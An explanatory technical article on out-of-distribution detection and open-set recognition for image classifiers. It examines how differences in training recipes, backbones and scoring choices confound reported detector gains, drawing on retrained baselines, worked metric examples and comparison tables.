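# Whether gains in out-of-distribution detection come from the method or from the training

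## How out-of-distribution detectors are scored and compared

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input lies outside a classifier's training data, usually because it belongs to none of the classes the classifier was trained on. A network that sorts animal photographs by species will label a photograph of a car as some species, often with high confidence, and an OOD detector is meant to flag that photograph. Researchers regularly publish new detectors, mostly for image classifiers, and tend to support each one with a gain of a few points on standard test sets. Such a gain may come from the underlying network instead of the detector. The network may be larger, or may have trained for longer or on more heavily distorted images, and any of these differences can change the score.

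A classifier's raw confidence is a poor measure of how familiar an input is. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier and got a predicted class probability of 91%. They also found that unfamiliar inputs still tend to receive lower confidence than familiar ones, which is enough for detection.

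Open-set recognition is a related field that studies how to classify images of known classes while rejecting images of unseen ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the enlarged release of a common benchmark, treats open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as essentially the same goal, pursued by two communities with separate test sets.

### Scores, thresholds and the two usual metrics

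A base classifier turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, in its next-to-last layer, then turns the features into one number per class, called logits. A softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The detector uses some of these quantities to compute a single score for how familiar the input is. It accepts inputs that score at or above a threshold as in-distribution (ID) and flags the rest as out-of-distribution (OOD). Practitioners usually set the threshold using only ID data, for instance so that 95% of it passes.

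A post-hoc method is a detector that works on a trained classifier without retraining it. A training-time method changes the loss, the data or the architecture during training to make detection easier.

The right threshold depends on the application, so most comparisons use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it as the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random OOD input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

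If a detector gives three familiar images scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three OOD images scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one familiar and one OOD image. The familiar image at 0.9 outscores all three OOD images, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 outscore two each. The familiar image scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 77.8%. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would not change it.

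The other common metric, FPR95, is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) counts familiar inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted as familiar when 95% of familiar inputs are accepted. Lower is better. With only three familiar images, reaching 95% means accepting all three, so the threshold is 0.4. One of the three OOD images scores above that, at 0.8, so FPR95 is 33.3%. If a better detector lowered that image's score to 0.5, AUROC would rise to eight pairs in nine, or 88.9%, but FPR95 would stay at 33.3%.

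Zhang and colleagues instead count the OOD inputs as positives. FPR95 is then the share of familiar images the detector wrongly flags while catching 95% of the OOD ones. On the original six scores it is 66.7%, twice the other figure. AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive. This is a good reason to prefer AUROC when comparing across papers, since an FPR95 copied from one paper into another's table may be a different quantity.

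The choice of metric also affects how large an improvement looks. Liu and colleagues replaced the softmax probability with their energy score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, without changing the network's weights. Average FPR95 fell by 18 points, from 51.04% to 33.01%, while average AUROC rose by only about one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%. On two of the six OOD test sets (a collection of textures and SVHN's photographs of house numbers), FPR95 improved but AUROC got worse.

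### What the detectors measure

The simplest detectors use only the classifier's output. Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline, is the probability of the top class. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed the maximum logit (MLS), which is the highest class score before the softmax. The two scores diverge when many classes look alike, because a classifier may then split its probability among several of them and give an ordinary image a low MSP. On CIFAR-10, the two differed by 0.14 AUROC points. On a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, average AUROC was 76.0% with MSP and 85.8% with the maximum logit.

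The energy score combines all the logits f₁ … f_K into log(exp f₁ + … + exp f_K), a smoothed version of their maximum. This is the negative of the energy, so a higher score means a more familiar input. Liu and colleagues show a familiar and an unfamiliar image whose softmax confidences are nearly equal, at 1.0 and 0.99, but whose energy-based scores are 11.19 and 7.11.

Other detectors use distances between features. KNN (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*) stores the features of the training images, each rescaled to length one, and measures how far a new image lies from its k-th nearest stored neighbour. The Mahalanobis detector (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*) fits a Gaussian to each class's features, with one covariance matrix Σ shared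 by all classes. For an image with features h, the score is the negative of the smallest value of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over all classes c, where μ_c is the class mean.

The Mahalanobis distance sums over every direction in feature space, including many that don't help separate familiar from unfamiliar images. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) proposes the relative Mahalanobis distance, which largely cancels the contribution of those directions by subtracting the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the subtraction raised AUROC from 74.91% to 81.01%.

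ReAct, ASH and SCALE edit the activations, the individual entries of the feature vector, and then pass the result to another score, usually energy.

- ReAct, which Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, introduced, caps each activation at a fixed ceiling, because OOD images tend to set off a few units unusually strongly. The default ceiling is the 90th percentile of activations on familiar data.
- ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes most of an input's activations and lightly adjusts the remainder.
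- SCALE, from *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement* (2023), grew out of an analysis that splits ASH into pruning and scaling. It keeps the scaling and drops the pruning.

GRAM computes Gram matrices at layers throughout the network. Each matrix measures how strongly pairs of feature channels respond together, and GRAM flags images whose matrices look abnormal.

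All of these quantities depend on the network as well as the image, because training determines the size of the logits, the length of the feature vectors and the spread of the activations. Mahalanobis scores, for example, perform erratically from one model to the next. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) link this to large differences in feature length, which violate the method's Gaussian assumption. Rescaling every feature vector to length one improved the method consistently across 44 models.

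### Training recipes and confounding

A training recipe is the set of choices behind a classifier, leaving out any part designed for detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, list four ingredients:

- augmentations, the random crops, flips and blends applied to training images;
- the loss function;
- the schedule, meaning how many passes (epochs) the network makes through the data and how the learning rate changes along the way;
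- regularisers such as label smoothing, which softens the target labels.

The backbone, meaning the network architecture and its size, is a separate choice, and it can shift detection scores too.

A comparison is confounded when two things change together and either could have produced the result. The KNN experiments contain an example. On CIFAR-10, the KNN detector reached an average AUROC of 94.55%, and a variant called KNN+ reached 97.93%. Both use the same distance rule and the same backbone, a small residual network called ResNet-18. But KNN used a network trained for 100 epochs with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, while KNN+ used one trained for 500 epochs with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. The starting learning rate also differed. Sun and colleagues credit the contrastive features for the improvement. That is plausible, but the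 longer training could also explain it, and these two runs are not enough to separate the two effects.

The same experiments include a Mahalanobis-type detector on each kind of network, so the figures fit into a small grid.

| Average AUROC on CIFAR-10 (%) | Cross-entropy, 100 epochs | Contrastive, 500 epochs | Change with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis-type distance | 86.50 | 97.15 | +10.65 |
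| KNN distance | 94.55 | 97.93 | +3.38 |
| Gain from using KNN | +8.05 | +0.78 | |

The bottom row gives the method effect, which is the change in score when only the detection method changes. The right-hand column gives the recipe effect, which is the change when only the training changes. The method effect is about eight points on the network in the left column and under one point on the contrastively trained network. The difference between these two effects, here 7.27 points, is the interaction. An experiment that fills in every cell of such a grid has a crossed design. This one is slightly imperfect because the contrastive Mahalanobis score comes from a separately published method, SSD+, whose implementation may differ in detail from the one in the left column. Even so, KNN's advantage over Mahalanobis distance would look large or marginal depending on which network was tested.

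### Why training-time methods are harder to compare

Differences in training are easy to rule out when comparing post-hoc methods, because every detector can run on the same checkpoint, one saved set of trained weights. The ReAct experiments did this with a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. MSP scored 81.99%, energy 86.17%, and ReAct followed by energy 92.95%. The 6.8-point difference between the last two cannot come from training, because the weights are identical.

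Comparing methods on a shared checkpoint does not show whether the gain carries over to other networks. Sun and colleagues measured a gain of 4.6 points from the same step on MobileNet-v2, a lighter backbone. The gain was 0.7 points on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on different OOD sets.

A training-time method always produces its own trained network, so a fair comparison needs a baseline network trained in exactly the same way but without the new component. Researchers have to train that baseline as carefully as the new network. If the baseline has a shorter training schedule or weaker augmentation, any resulting gap in scores will look like a gain from the new method.

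Energy can be used as a post-hoc score or in a training loss. Liu and colleagues also tried the second, fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 network for ten epochs with an added loss that pushes apart the energies of familiar images and of a large auxiliary collection of outliers. Average FPR95 dropped from 33.01% with the post-hoc score to 3.32%, but that drop combines the effects of the new loss, extra training and much more data. Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that also fine-tunes on outliers, is a more informative comparison because the energy version adopted its training settings. It reached 8.53%, so the new loss improves FPR95 by about five points and AUROC by about 0.6.

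### How small the margins are

These issues matter because new detectors tend to win by small margins. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, collected the best and second-best detectors from the first OpenOOD benchmark. Near-OOD test sets are hard because they closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD sets resemble it only remotely. VIM, which appears several times, combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features are from those of the training set.

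| Training data | Test group | Best detector (AUROC, %) | Second best | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | near-OOD | Mahalanobis (98.0) | KNN | 1.5 |
| MNIST (digits) | far-OOD | GRAM (99.8) | MLS | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | near-OOD | KNN (90.5) | VIM | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | far-OOD | KNN (92.8) | VIM | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | near-OOD | MLS (81.0) | MSP | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | far-OOD | VIM (82.4) | KNN | 0.2 |
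| ImageNet | near-OOD | KNN (80.8) | VIM | 0.9 |
| ImageNet | far-OOD | VIM (98.4) | KNN | 0.4 |

The largest gap is 2.5 points, and six of the eight are below one point. These gaps are between the leading detectors, so they understate how far the best ones have improved on a weak baseline, but claims to the state of the art usually rest on them. The later OpenOOD release has similar margins. Among post-hoc methods on an ImageNet ResNet-50, ASH leads ReAct by 0.8 points on near-OOD data and 2.1 points on far-OOD data.

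Changing the classifier alone can produce a difference of that size. Liu and colleagues and the ReAct paper both report results for the energy score on CIFAR-10, averaged over OOD test sets with the same six names. Liu and colleagues got 91.88% with a WideResNet, a residual network with wider layers, while the ReAct paper got 93.57% with a ResNet-18. Both used the same formula for the detector, though image preprocessing may account for part of the difference. The 1.7-point difference is larger than seven of the eight gaps in the table. Energy's lead over MSP also differed, at 1.0 point on the WideResNet and 2.4 on the ResNet-18. Szyc and colleagues found that even with the same backbone and training recipe, a new random seed can shift a detector's score by more than these margins.

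## A longer-trained baseline that caught up with the state of the art

Differences in training can distort a comparison by far more than the point or two that separates leading detectors. In open-set recognition, for example, researchers spent several years comparing new methods with a softmax baseline that scored 57.7% AUROC on the TinyImageNet benchmark. The best methods led this baseline by more than 20 points. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) retrained the same small network for longer, using standard image-classification techniques. Its AUROC rose to 83.0%, above every published result in their comparison.

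### Where the figure of 57.7 came from

Neal and colleagues set up the benchmarks in *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (2018). They divided a dataset's classes into known and unknown, trained a classifier on the known ones, and tested how well its scores separated the two groups. MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 each have six known and four unknown classes. In CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, the classifier learns four CIFAR-10 classes, and the unknown images come from 10 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. TinyImageNet is the hardest, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown. Researchers average the results over five random divisions of the classes, called splits. Many also use the same backbone, VGG32, which has nine convolutional layers.

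Later papers adopted both this protocol and its baseline scores. Oza and Patel (2019), in *C2AE*, state in a table caption that every value except their own comes from the 2018 paper. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* (2020), which introduced OpenHybrid, reports the same 57.7%. So does *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2021), which proposed ARPL+CS. C2AE beat that baseline by 17.1 points, OpenHybrid by 21.6 and ARPL+CS by 20.5.

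Vaze and colleagues checked the public code behind the 2018 paper and found that Neal and colleagues had trained all their models for only 30 epochs. They then trained the baseline for 100 epochs, using the hyperparameters from the ARPL+CS paper, and it scored 68.9%, 11.2 points above the published figure. This closed more than half of the gap to ARPL+CS without any change to the detector.

The 11.2 points may reflect a different loss as well as longer training. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2018 baseline used a hinge loss, which they say can make optimisation difficult, and they replaced it with cross-entropy in a second experiment.

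That second experiment also shows how far out of date the copied figures were. Its metric was the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which combines classification with detection. A known image counts towards OSCR only if the network classifies it correctly and scores it above an unknown image. AUROC requires only the higher score, so OSCR can never exceed AUROC for the same network and score.

On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy baseline that Chen and colleagues trained had an OSCR of 83.8%, so its AUROC must have been at least 83.8%, but their AUROC table lists the baseline at 67.7%. The same mismatch appears on all six benchmarks. If the splits were comparable, ARPL+CS's lead on CIFAR-10 over a baseline from the same laboratory was at most 7.2 points, while the table implies 23.3.

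### What ARPL+CS changes

ARPL stands for adversarial reciprocal points learning. For each known class k, training learns a reciprocal point P_k, which represents everything that class k is not. An image whose features f lie far from P_k gets a high probability of belonging to class k. The distance combines a squared Euclidean term with a dot product:

d(f, P_k) = ‖f − P_k‖² / m − f · P_k

Here m is the number of features, and a softmax over these distances gives the class probabilities. A second loss term penalises the network when the Euclidean part exceeds a learned radius. This keeps the features within a bounded region, with known classes near the edge and, ideally, unknown images near the middle.

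CS stands for confusing samples. A generator network learns to make images that resemble the training data but lie about equally far from every reciprocal point, and the classifier trains on them as stand-ins for unknown classes. At test time, the detection score is the largest distance from the image's features to any reciprocal point. ARPL+CS thus changes the loss, the training data and the score, so a comparison with the baseline measures their combined effect.

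### Retraining the baseline one step at a time

Vaze and colleagues improved the TinyImageNet baseline in stages, all with the VGG32 backbone. They started with a step schedule, which cuts the learning rate sharply at intervals, whereas a cosine schedule lowers it smoothly. Restarts return the learning rate to its initial value, here at epochs 200 and 400, and warmup raises it gradually from zero over the first 20 epochs. CutOut blanks out a patch of each training image, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions such as rotations and colour shifts.

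| Change from the row above | Accuracy on known classes (%) | AUROC (%) | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: 100 epochs, step schedule, random crops, softmax score | 64.3 | 68.9 | |
| Maximum logit as the score | 64.3 | 69.6 | +0.7 |
| 200 epochs and cosine schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 | +5.2 |
| CutOut | 77.6 | 75.4 | +0.6 |
| RandAugment in place of CutOut | 79.8 | 76.6 | +1.2 |
| 600 epochs and two restarts | 82.5 | 78.2 | +1.6 |
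| Warmup | 82.5 | 78.4 | +0.2 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 | +4.6 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3 | 84.0 | +1.0 |

Before the ensemble is added, the baseline rises 14.1 points, from 68.9% to 83.0%. Changes in training account for 13.4 of those points. The other 0.7 come from the only change to the detector, a switch from the softmax score to the maximum logit. Vaze and colleagues left the ensemble out of their comparison with other methods, so 83.0% is their main result.

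Two of the steps change both the training length and the learning-rate schedule. One moves to 200 epochs and introduces the cosine schedule, and the other moves to 600 epochs and introduces restarts. Together they add 6.8 points, but the experiment can't separate the effect of longer training from the effect of the schedule.

The table lists label smoothing and warmup separately, and label smoothing accounts for nearly all of their combined gain. It added 4.6 points, almost as much as increasing training from 100 to 200 epochs. Researchers disagree about how label smoothing affects detection, and this gain was measured on TinyImageNet. On the other five datasets, Vaze and colleagues got the best results without label smoothing.

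They chose the strength of RandAugment and label smoothing by holding out a fifth of the known-class training images from one split and maximising classification accuracy on them. They used no unknown-class images for tuning, so the higher AUROC didn't come from fitting the recipe to the detection test. Accuracy rose with it, from 64.3% to 84.2% over the same steps.

### Results on all six benchmarks

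Vaze and colleagues then trained the baseline for 600 epochs on every benchmark. They trained ARPL+CS the same way, retuning augmentation and label smoothing for it. The published scores below come from the original papers.

| AUROC (%) | Published baseline | Published OpenHybrid | Published ARPL+CS | Retrained baseline, maximum logit | Retrained ARPL+CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
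| SVHN | 88.6 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 95.0 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 96.2 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 79.0 | 93.4 | 93.0 | 94.6 | 94.5 |

The retrained baseline beat the published scores of both older methods on four benchmarks, by 3.7 points on TinyImageNet and by a point or less on the other three. Both older methods scored slightly higher than the baseline on MNIST, and OpenHybrid scored 1.4 points higher on CIFAR-10.

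Once ARPL+CS also used the new recipe, the two methods performed almost equally well. Each led on three benchmarks, by no more than half a point, and their averages differed by 0.03 points.

The choice of score mattered more outside TinyImageNet. With the original softmax score, the retrained baseline averaged 92.8%, just below both published methods, and beat them only on TinyImageNet. Switching to the maximum logit raised the average by 1.7 points and the CIFAR-10 result by 3.5. So training explains most of the baseline's 15.6-point average improvement, but the baseline also needed the maximum logit on three of the four benchmarks where it overtook the older methods. The maximum logit is a reasonable part of a baseline because it takes no extra computation, but using it is still a change of method.

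The new recipe improved OSRCI, the method that Neal and colleagues had proposed alongside the benchmarks, much less than it improved the softmax baseline. OSRCI generates images close to the known classes and trains the classifier to put them in an extra "unknown" class. On TinyImageNet, it originally led the baseline by 0.9 points, 58.6% to 57.7%. After retraining, it reached 62.6% and the baseline reached 82.7%, leaving OSRCI 20.1 points behind. Vaze and colleagues updated only OSRCI's final classifier, so updating its image generator too might have helped more.

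### The attempt to reproduce OpenHybrid

OpenHybrid attaches a density model to the classifier's features. This model is a normalising flow, which consists of invertible steps and computes how probable a feature vector is under the training distribution. OpenHybrid classifies images with improbable features as unknown.

Vaze and colleagues also trained OpenHybrid in their own setting, where it fell well short of its published scores. They think this is probably because the original was trained for 10,000 epochs with batches of 1,024 images, while theirs was trained for 600 epochs with batches of 128. They describe both figures as ten times larger in the original, but the ratios are about 17 and 8. Because larger batches mean fewer weight updates per epoch, the original training made only about twice as many updates, but it processed about 17 times as many images.

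This would have been hard to match from the paper alone. *Hybrid Models for Open Set Recognition* lists optimisers and learning rates in its implementation section, but not the number of epochs or the batch size.

The failed reproduction leaves OpenHybrid's lead on CIFAR-10 unexplained. The density model may detect unknown classes better than the maximum logit does, or training for 10,000 epochs may have produced better features that would have helped the baseline too. To tell which, researchers would need to train the baseline on the longer schedule or run OpenHybrid successfully on the shorter one. The reproduction may also contain an error.

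### Separating method, recipe and interaction

The TinyImageNet results for ARPL+CS and the baseline can fill a two-by-two grid. Write A(m, r) for the AUROC of method m trained with recipe r. In this notation, the three quantities from the KNN example are:

- the method effect under recipe r: M(r) = A(ARPL+CS, r) − A(baseline, r)
- the recipe effect for method m: R(m) = A(m, long) − A(m, short)
- the interaction: I = M(long) − M(short)

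The short recipe runs for 100 epochs, and the long recipe for 600 with augmentation, warmup and label smoothing. The baseline uses the maximum logit in both columns.

| TinyImageNet AUROC (%) | Short recipe | Long recipe | Recipe effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.6 | 83.0 | +13.4 |
| ARPL+CS | 78.2 | 82.5 | +4.3 |
| Method effect | +8.6 | −0.5 | |

The long recipe improved the baseline by 13.4 points and ARPL+CS by 4.3, a difference large enough to remove the method's advantage. The interaction is therefore 4.3 − 13.4 = −9.1 points. Subtracting the method effects gives the same result, −0.5 − 8.6 = −9.1, because both calculations use the same four cells. With the softmax score instead of the maximum logit, the method effects are +9.3 and −0.2, so the pattern doesn't depend on how the baseline scores images.

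The 100% ceiling on AUROC can't account for this interaction. A ceiling can create an interaction by squeezing differences between high scores, but stretching or compressing the scale here would still leave one method effect roughly zero and the other clear, even though their sizes would change.

Going from the short-recipe baseline to the long-recipe ARPL+CS raises AUROC by 12.9 points, from 69.6% to 82.5%. The share of that gain attributed to the method depends heavily on whether the method or the training recipe is changed first.

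| Order in which changes earn credit | Credit to method | Credit to recipe | Method's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method first, then recipe | +8.6 | +4.3 | 67% |
| Recipe first, then method | −0.5 | +13.4 | −4% |
| Average of the two orders | +4.05 | +8.85 | 31% |

Each of the three rows adds up to 12.9 points, so the total gives no reason to prefer one. The change counted first is credited with its full effect on the weak starting network, and the second only with what it adds on top. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, treats method and recipe symmetrically. But the resulting 4.05 points for ARPL+CS is not the gain from adding it to either baseline.

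The answers would agree only if the interaction were zero. When it is large, as here, the useful figure is the method effect under the recipe a team will use, which is +8.6 for the 100-epoch recipe and −0.5 for the long one.

### Weak points in the comparison

Vaze and colleagues trained the networks behind three of the grid's four cells themselves, but took the fourth, the 78.2% for ARPL+CS, from the method's original paper. They also trained ARPL+CS with its original settings for a separate experiment on classification accuracy, but reported those scores only as points on a graph.

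The two laboratories got different results for the baseline. Chen and colleagues reported an OSCR of 60.8% for their cross-entropy baseline on TinyImageNet, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points across splits. Vaze and colleagues, using nominally the same hyperparameters, got 51.4%. If the baseline in Chen's laboratory was also better at detection, the +8.6 overstates what ARPL+CS contributed under the short recipe. In Chen's experiment, ARPL+CS led the baseline by 5.1 points of OSCR, though the +8.6 is measured in a different metric.

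The −0.5 in the other column is too small to distinguish from zero. In the experiments with the original ARPL settings, AUROC on TinyImageNet varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for the baseline and 1.6 for ARPL+CS, so an average over five splits has a standard error of 0.6 or 0.7 points. The baseline runs also all used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much a different seed would change them. The evidence supports a tie under the long recipe rather than the conclusion that ARPL+CS makes detection worse.

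Vaze and colleagues added the changes in a single sequence, so each gain in the step-by-step table depends on the changes that came before it. Label smoothing added 4.6 points to a network already trained for 600 epochs with RandAugment and warmup. The table doesn't show whether it would have added more or less at 100 epochs with random crops. Ranking the ingredients by their gains in one sequence would therefore be a mistake, as it would be for the method and the recipe.

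ARPL+CS also used more computing time than the baseline for the same number of epochs. On TinyImageNet, the baseline took 2.5 hours per split and ARPL+CS took 7.5, largely because ARPL+CS has a generator to train as well. In the same time, the baseline could have run for about 1,800 epochs, or three baseline networks could have formed an ensemble. This imbalance favours ARPL+CS, so the finding that a plain classifier can match it still holds, and the baseline might have come out ahead with equal computing time.

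### Larger images and other kinds of test

Vaze and colleagues repeated the comparison on the Semantic Shift Benchmark, a new set of tests covering bird species, car models, aircraft variants and ImageNet. The benchmark sorts the unknown classes into easy and hard groups by their similarity to the known ones. The backbone was a ResNet-50. ARPL+CS was too computationally demanding to train at this size, so they used ARPL without the confusing samples. They ran both methods themselves, so this comparison doesn't rely on a copied figure as the TinyImageNet grid does.

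| Dataset | Accuracy: baseline, ARPL (%) | AUROC on easy classes: baseline, ARPL (%) | AUROC on hard classes: baseline, ARPL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 86.2, 85.9 | 88.3, 83.5 | 79.3, 75.5 |
| Cars | 97.1, 96.9 | 94.0, 94.8 | 82.2, 83.6 |
| Aircraft | 91.7, 91.5 | 90.7, 87.0 | 82.3, 77.7 |
| ImageNet | 78.8, 78.2 | 78.7, 79.3 | 72.8, 74.0 |

Vaze and colleagues call the difference between the methods negligible, which is fair for accuracy but less so for detection. The baseline leads by 3.7 to 4.8 points on birds and aircraft, and ARPL leads by 0.6 to 1.4 on cars and ImageNet. Averaged over all eight tests, the baseline is 1.6 points ahead. ARPL has no consistent advantage here, but the choice of method still matters on individual datasets.

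Training also differed in the ImageNet comparison. The baseline was an existing cross-entropy network with no further training, while the ARPL network started from a trained checkpoint and was trained for ten more epochs with the ARPL loss. Those extra epochs might explain ARPL's small lead. Training the baseline for ten more epochs with ordinary cross-entropy would have controlled for this.

They also tried the maximum logit on standard out-of-distribution tests, where the unfamiliar images come from other datasets. For CIFAR-10, it averaged 95.1% on a WideResNet trained with automatically chosen augmentations, against 91.9% for the energy score and 94.1% for VOS, a method that trains on synthetic outliers. The other methods' figures came from earlier papers, so this comparison has the same flaw as the old one with the 57.7% baseline, but this time the baseline had the better-trained network.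 Energy and the maximum logit are closely related scores, so most of the 3.2-point gap between them probably reflects that difference in training. On CIFAR-100, the maximum logit scored 80.8% even with the better network, below the published 84.1% for Mahalanobis.

A fairer test used ResNet-50 networks that Vaze and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. With CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the maximum logit scored 77.7% and ARPL+CS scored 73.0%. On a stronger CIFAR-100 network from earlier work, the maximum logit reached 83.2%, a gain of 5.5 points with no change to the detector.

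### How later papers used the result

*Dynamic Against Dynamic* (2024) still lists the old softmax baseline at 57.7% on TinyImageNet, next to OpenHybrid at 79.3%, in a table of results under the standard protocol. The table shows a gap of more than 20 points, even though a well-trained softmax baseline had by then reached 82.7%.

Other researchers have adopted the stronger baseline and report much smaller gains. *SmoothOperator* (2026) adds modified label smoothing to networks that use the maximum logit, and tests them on birds, cars and aircraft. Across twelve comparisons, the change in AUROC ranges from a loss of 0.24 points to a gain of 1.48. Most changes are within about one standard deviation of the baseline's results.

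*Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) comes closer to a crossed design by applying the same post-hoc scores to ordinary networks and to networks trained with ARPL. On the CIFAR+1 benchmark, the softmax score reached an AUROC of 93.7% on the ordinary networks and 93.9% on the ARPL ones, each with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Using the maximum logit instead of softmax on the ordinary networks raised AUROC to 96.6%, a gain of 2.9 points, compared with 0.2 from ARPL training.

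## Training length, stopping point and random seed

The retraining that raised the open-set baseline from 57.7% to 83.0% doesn't isolate the effect of extra epochs. Vaze and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism, that training lengthens the feature vectors of known classes. In the few comparisons where little besides training length changes, detection scores change by about a point. On some networks, a different random seed or final epoch changes them by much more.

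### How longer training can raise logit scores

Vaze and colleagues trained the VGG32 network on six CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average length, or norm, of its feature vectors on test images. At the start, images from known and unseen classes had vectors of similar length. As training continued, the vectors grew much more for the known classes.

The growth follows from the cross-entropy loss. Let Φ(x) be the features of an image x whose correct class is c, and let wⱼ be the weights that turn features into the logit for class j. The network in this experiment had no bias terms in its last layer, so the loss is

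L = −w_c · Φ(x) + log Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · Φ(x))

Now write the features as a length r times a direction u, and let aⱼ = wⱼ · u. Each logit is then r·aⱼ, and the loss changes with the length at the rate

dL/dr = Σⱼ pⱼaⱼ − a_c

where pⱼ is the softmax probability of class j. The sum is a probability-weighted average of the aⱼ. If the network classifies the image correctly, a_c is the largest of them and exceeds the average. A longer vector then always lowers the loss, though by less and less as p_c approaches 1. If the network favours a wrong class, the average overtakes a_c at some length, and beyond that point a longer vector raises the loss.

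With three classes and a = (1, 0, 0), increasing the length from 2 to 5 cuts the loss from 0.24 to 0.01 if the first class is correct, but raises it from 2.24 to 5.01 if the second is correct. Training therefore lengthens the vectors of easy images and limits the growth of those of hard ones. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, counters this growth, but Vaze and colleagues still saw the vectors lengthen.

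They argue that the network gives an image from an unseen class a short vector, as it does a hard training image. The formula can't establish this, because the loss doesn't include unseen classes. The evidence is the vector lengths measured on one small network and one dataset. An unseen class that closely resembles a known one could still produce long vectors.

The maximum logit is r times the largest aⱼ, so it rises in proportion to the feature norm r. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they lose some of the information about the norm. With two classes, logits of 10 and 8 give the same top probability, 88%, as logits of 3 and 1. In the VGG32 experiment, the maximum logit separated known from unseen classes better than softmax did, and the feature norm alone also worked well as a score.

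This account may also explain why switching the retrained baselines from softmax to the maximum logit helped much more on CIFAR-10 than on TinyImageNet. Only the TinyImageNet recipe used label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence and so probably limits how large the logits grow. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

But a better classifier doesn't always have longer feature vectors. Krumpl and colleagues compared a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with three others trained with heavier augmentation or regularisation. All three were more accurate than the standard network and had shorter feature vectors. The maximum logit's FPR95 against iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, was 77.5% for the most heavily regularised network and 30.6% for the standard one. This agrees with the idea that the maximum logit relies on feature length, but it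 also shows that training a more accurate classifier doesn't always improve detection.

### Comparisons that change mainly the length

Krumpl and colleagues tested ResNet-50 checkpoints that include two families, MoCo v3 and PixMix, in which the listed difference between checkpoints is the number of training epochs. MoCo v3 is a contrastive method that learns features without labels. PixMix is an augmentation that blends training photographs with patterned pictures. The detection scores below are averages over 21 detectors and eight OOD test sets.

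| Training on ImageNet | Epochs | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 100 | 68.99 | 84.11 | 50.33 |
| MoCo v3 | 300 | 72.84 | 85.34 | 50.55 |
| MoCo v3 | 1,000 | 74.62 | 85.58 | 49.76 |
| PixMix | 90 | 77.43 | 88.07 | 44.60 |
| PixMix | 180 | 78.18 | 87.29 | 46.45 |

Training MoCo v3 for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised accuracy by 5.6 points and AUROC by 1.5, though the last 700 epochs added only 0.2 points of AUROC. FPR95 barely changed. The feature-norm account doesn't explain the AUROC gain, because cross-entropy trained only the final classification layer of these networks. Longer contrastive training must have improved the features in some other way.

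With PixMix, doubling the training length raised accuracy by 0.8 points but lowered AUROC by 0.8 points and worsened FPR95 by 1.9 points. Extra epochs can therefore improve classification while making detection slightly worse.

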